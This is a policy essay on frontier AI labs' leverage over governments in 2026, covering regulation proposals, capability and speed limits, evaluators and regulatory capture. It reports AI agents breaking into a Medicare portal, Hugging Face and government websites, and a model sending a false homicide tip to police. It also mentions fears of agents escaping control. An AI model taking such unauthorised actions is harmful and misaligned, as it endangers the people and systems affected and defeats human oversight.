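In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not find out until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning tougher rules. If OpenAI knew about the breach before September, it had kept important information from a foreign government. But Australia was evidently willing to threaten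 regulation even though it has no frontier lab to replace OpenAI. A harder test is whether it will pass a law that OpenAI strongly dislikes.

### Labs or Washington

The US government holds most of the leverage over America's allies. It can stop a lab from serving them, and the lab cannot rule this out by contract. As a result, the labs are less useful to foreign governments and have less bargaining power with them. For example, Anthropic might promise ENISA access to every future version of Mythos, but the European Commission now knows that an American official could block that access overnight.

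The labs have some power of their own, since they choose which foreign organisations see a new model first. Anthropic's choices left European banks waiting to learn about flaws in their own systems. A lab could try to exchange early access for lighter regulation, but its competitors would have to withhold access too, and OpenAI was eager to help the Europeans.

The labs can also benefit from American trade threats in disputes over regulation. When Trump threatens tariffs over European technology rules, OpenAI and Google may get milder rules without threatening to leave. But he could make the same threat on behalf of carmakers or farmers, so this leverage depends little on the labs making the best AI. He could also give up the labs' interests in exchange for something he wants more.

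Washington's control over access has limits too. Each time it cuts allies off, they have more reason to buy from someone else, as Palantir discovered in France. The threat of a cutoff is most powerful while allies believe Washington is unlikely to carry it out, because they will build public services on American models only if they believe that.

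## When the labs ask to be regulated

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits on their own industry. Companies more often use their influence to avoid rules, so some critics suspected that the two labs wanted rules their smaller competitors could not afford to follow. The episode also tests the labs' leverage. The two with the most revenue asked Washington for much the same thing at the same time, and by early December Congress had passed none of it.

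### The September warnings

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because labs were using it to build the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Nobody was hurt, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

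He proposed three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of other labs.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
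3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

The labs could not take the second step alone. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development and had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

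### Self-regulation with Trump's blessing

President Trump led the opposition. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that he called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" on 14 September. He also dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. In opposing the limits OpenAI requested, Trump appealed to the same fear of China that OpenAI had used against state AI laws in 2025.

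He preferred a voluntary arrangement. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported in October that he had endorsed a basic framework under which AI companies would regulate themselves and possibly each other. It called this a "national self-governing structure", which seems too grand. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company were working on different versions, and none had to take part.

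Some companies also made their own plans to share their wealth. Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $88 billion at the company's first-day market value. Musk promised every American child a share in SpaceX. OpenAI's proposed 5% stake for the government would at least give elected officials some control over the money, but the other two plans let the donor set the terms.

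### Anthropic's draft bill

Meanwhile, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would periodically examine each lab and its models and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

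Safety advocates objected to nearly every part of this. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, the House bill introduced in July:

- *Evaluators.* The FRONTIER Act would license them. Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves, and Politico reported that labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. Charlie Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits.
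- *Blocking a model.* The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm of a block to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
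- *State powers.* Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- *Later changes.* The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter.

Hashim also found that Anthropic's draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, including with better provisions on labs' security and on models that escape containment. The draft's 50-casualty threshold, which attracted much of the anger, resembles the language of California's SB 53. But the California law uses that language to describe the risks a lab must plan for, while Anthropic's draft would use it to set the point at which the government may intervene.

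Anthropic's recent history explains the draft well. The June export order had forced the company to switch off two models without a judge's involvement. Under a law like the draft, the jailbreak behind that order, as Anthropic described it, would fall far short of justifying a block. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer quoted by Hashim, thought Anthropic feared rules enforced against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone.

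The company soon made concessions. Its head of federal affairs said the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that federal rules should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Advocates whose only leverage over Anthropic was their approval had evidently helped to change its position in six weeks.

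### OpenAI's limit on capability

OpenAI proposed a different kind of rule. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Suppose a model reads a passage of *N* words and, before each word, assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next. Then

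perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, equivalent to choosing at random among eight equally likely words. A better model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If the labs agreed not to go below a perplexity of 5, they could all build the first model. They could build the second only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone, when they would agree on a lower limit.

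On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman backed the general idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own figures for loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards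 and trains it to write code and solve scientific problems, so a lab could keep its perplexity at 5.1 and still make the model far more capable.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Whom it would bind | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei, September) | Outside evaluators get access like an employee's | Anthropic by choice, other labs if governments require it | Anthropic has begun |
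| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Regular evaluations, with a court able to block a dangerous model | Frontier developers | Anthropic has promised revisions |
| Common limits (OpenAI, November) | No lab crosses a capability limit before its safeguards are ready | Labs that agree to it | Anthropic has offered to collaborate |
| Five principles (Amodei, November) | Assessments, audits, evaluators, a speed limit and pacing | Frontier developers | Outline for a future law |

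### Would the rules shut out competitors?

Those who suspect that the labs want rules for their own benefit are accusing them of regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement of the theory in 1971, concluding that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this to technology. A few large companies gain a lot from a favourable rule, while millions of people each lose too little to fight it. Dickinson concludes that rules written for a particular technology tend to entrench the companies already selling it.

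Critics saw self-interest in the labs' requests for regulation. Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, argued that by calling AI dangerous and itself responsible, Anthropic was inviting the government to tilt the market in its favour, though it granted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may sincerely believe the warnings. Karpf noted that when Amodei called for a slower AI race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) asked whether the labs just wanted to block new competitors.

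The thresholds in the actual bills only partly support this charge. Suppose a yearly audit costs $20 million. Anthropic earns that in about two hours. For a company just above the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion spent on developing AI, the audit would cost 40% of its revenue but only 2% of what it had spent on AI. A small start-up would be exempt, so the rule would be hardest on a well-funded challenger with few customers, like xAI in its early days.

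OpenAI had argued for exempting weaker systems before. Its *Governance of superintelligence* warned against applying standards like those for the most powerful future systems to technology "far below this bar".

Unlike an audit, a capability limit would bind the leader first. If Anthropic reached the limit and stopped, a lab six months behind could keep working and catch up in six months. A company trying to protect its lead would do better to ask for a limit on the speed of progress, which would keep every lab moving at the same rate and preserve the gaps between them. Anthropic, the leader in revenue, has proposed a speed limit, and OpenAI has proposed a capability limit. That may be a coincidence, since Amodei's speed limit concerns AI that improves itself, but Congress should take note of it.

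A ceiling poses a greater risk to open-weight developers. OpenAI can monitor how customers use its models and cut off their access, but a developer that has published a model's weights can do neither. If the milestone for crossing a limit included monitoring models after release, an open-weight developer might never reach it. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so their developers would soon face this problem. An American law would also be hard to enforce against Moonshot in Beijing, so it would mostly stop the American open-weight developers that Congress wants to support.

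A slower race would be expensive for the labs that asked for it, since they need rapid growth to pay for the computing they have promised to buy. Some people with no shares in either company also want limits, many of them stricter ones. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, has told people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier labs. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule that suits a company is not proof of regulatory capture.

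But companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized some goals. The channel they named most often, in 15 of the interviews, was agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems politicians discuss.

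Both worries apply to the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's draft bill would have replaced state laws with audits that labs could pay for and a very high bar for blocking a model. Anthropic would have benefited from the bill even if it kept no competitors out. On agenda-setting, Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said companies were again talking about existential risk while neglecting present dangers such as the military use of AI.

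A third possibility is that technical claims about AI safety redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. Yew and Judge (2025) show that this can happen, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). The labs' warnings did end in a voluntary scheme. But Amodei had asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for other labs, and Trump's dislike of regulation is enough to explain the outcome, even if the companies never planned it.

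The present evidence only weakly supports the charge that the labs want to shut out small competitors. It much more strongly supports the charge that Anthropic tried to write lenient rules for itself, at least for the October draft.

### What only the labs know

To set any of these limits, a government would need to know how fast AI is improving inside the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that people outside the labs cannot currently see this. It offers three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are useful, but Anthropic chose them and supplied the numbers.

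The best attempt at an outside check came in November. The evaluation group METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This supports the first of Amodei's reasons for slowing down. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to the group's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

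Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This makes sense if a method for speeding up research would help competitors, and it fits the company's fear of a race. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A senator who reads the public report cannot choose between them, and must trust METR's judgement and Anthropic's choice of what to hide.

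Embedded evaluators would not fully solve this. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors answer to the government, and a bank cannot redact what they tell their agency. An evaluator whose access depends on a lab's goodwill is in a weaker position. Government testers at CAISI can measure what a finished model does, but they learn little from this about how quickly the lab is building the next one.

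Labs could also gain influence by flooding regulators with technical material, a tactic legal scholars call information capture. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 AI-related federal requests for comment and proposed rules. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little evidence that public comments alone lead to information capture. That finding is limited to public comments, however, and a frontier lab's main advantage is its unpublished research.

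Rivalry between the labs reduces that advantage. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve because OpenAI had published its own, and wrote that he was "responding in kind". Officials can use one lab's disclosures to ask why another has made none, but they would need a law to obtain facts that every lab would rather keep quiet.

### "Please shut up"

Anthropic's handling of its own incidents soon showed how withholding information could damage a lab's standing with officials. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had improperly interacted with government websites. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company told American officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected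 agencies once its reviews were complete. One of its models had also sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

The White House then announced that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm. VandeHei and Allen reported that its Super Intelligence Force said, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." Trump had endorsed voluntary oversight only weeks earlier. Anthropic's silence gained it a couple of weeks of quiet at most, and the whole industry got a new demand in return.

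Curi found that by late October, lawmakers and officials in both parties wished AI executives would stop talking and build their products safely. Republican senator John Curtis said the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to sell AI to the public. Bernie Moreno, another Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Democrats distrusted the executives for other reasons. Representative Ro Khanna said people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe, and Senator Chris Murphy wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI.

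Trump and many Democrats don't sound afraid of the labs. Trump rejected the labs' warnings, while the Democrats shared the concern but did not want the companies to write the solution. Anthropic had weakened its case by publicly calling for strict oversight while privately circulating a mild bill. OpenAI had a similar problem. New York assemblyman Alex Bores called its proposals vague and said it ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating.

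Congress's inaction is weaker evidence about the labs' leverage than it looks, because Congress was struggling to pass anything, and an industry with more support there might also have failed. When reporters raised AI legislation in September, the Republican senator Rick Scott asked, "Did we balance a budget? Oh, did we pass a budget?" That month Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, judged agreement on federal AI rules "almost unimaginable this year".

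The labs had no good threat, either. They could have threatened to stop training new models until Washington acted, but each would have lost customers to any lab that carried on, and a president who thought the danger was a hoax would have blamed them for helping China. They kept building instead, which made their warnings easier to dismiss.

None of the labs' proposals had become law by early December. Embedded evaluators came closest to becoming policy, because the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry, but labs could still decline. The White House took a firmer tone when it ordered labs to report incidents, in response to one lab's mistake. That order was a task force statement without the force of a statute, but after the June export order, a lab would have been rash to ignore it.
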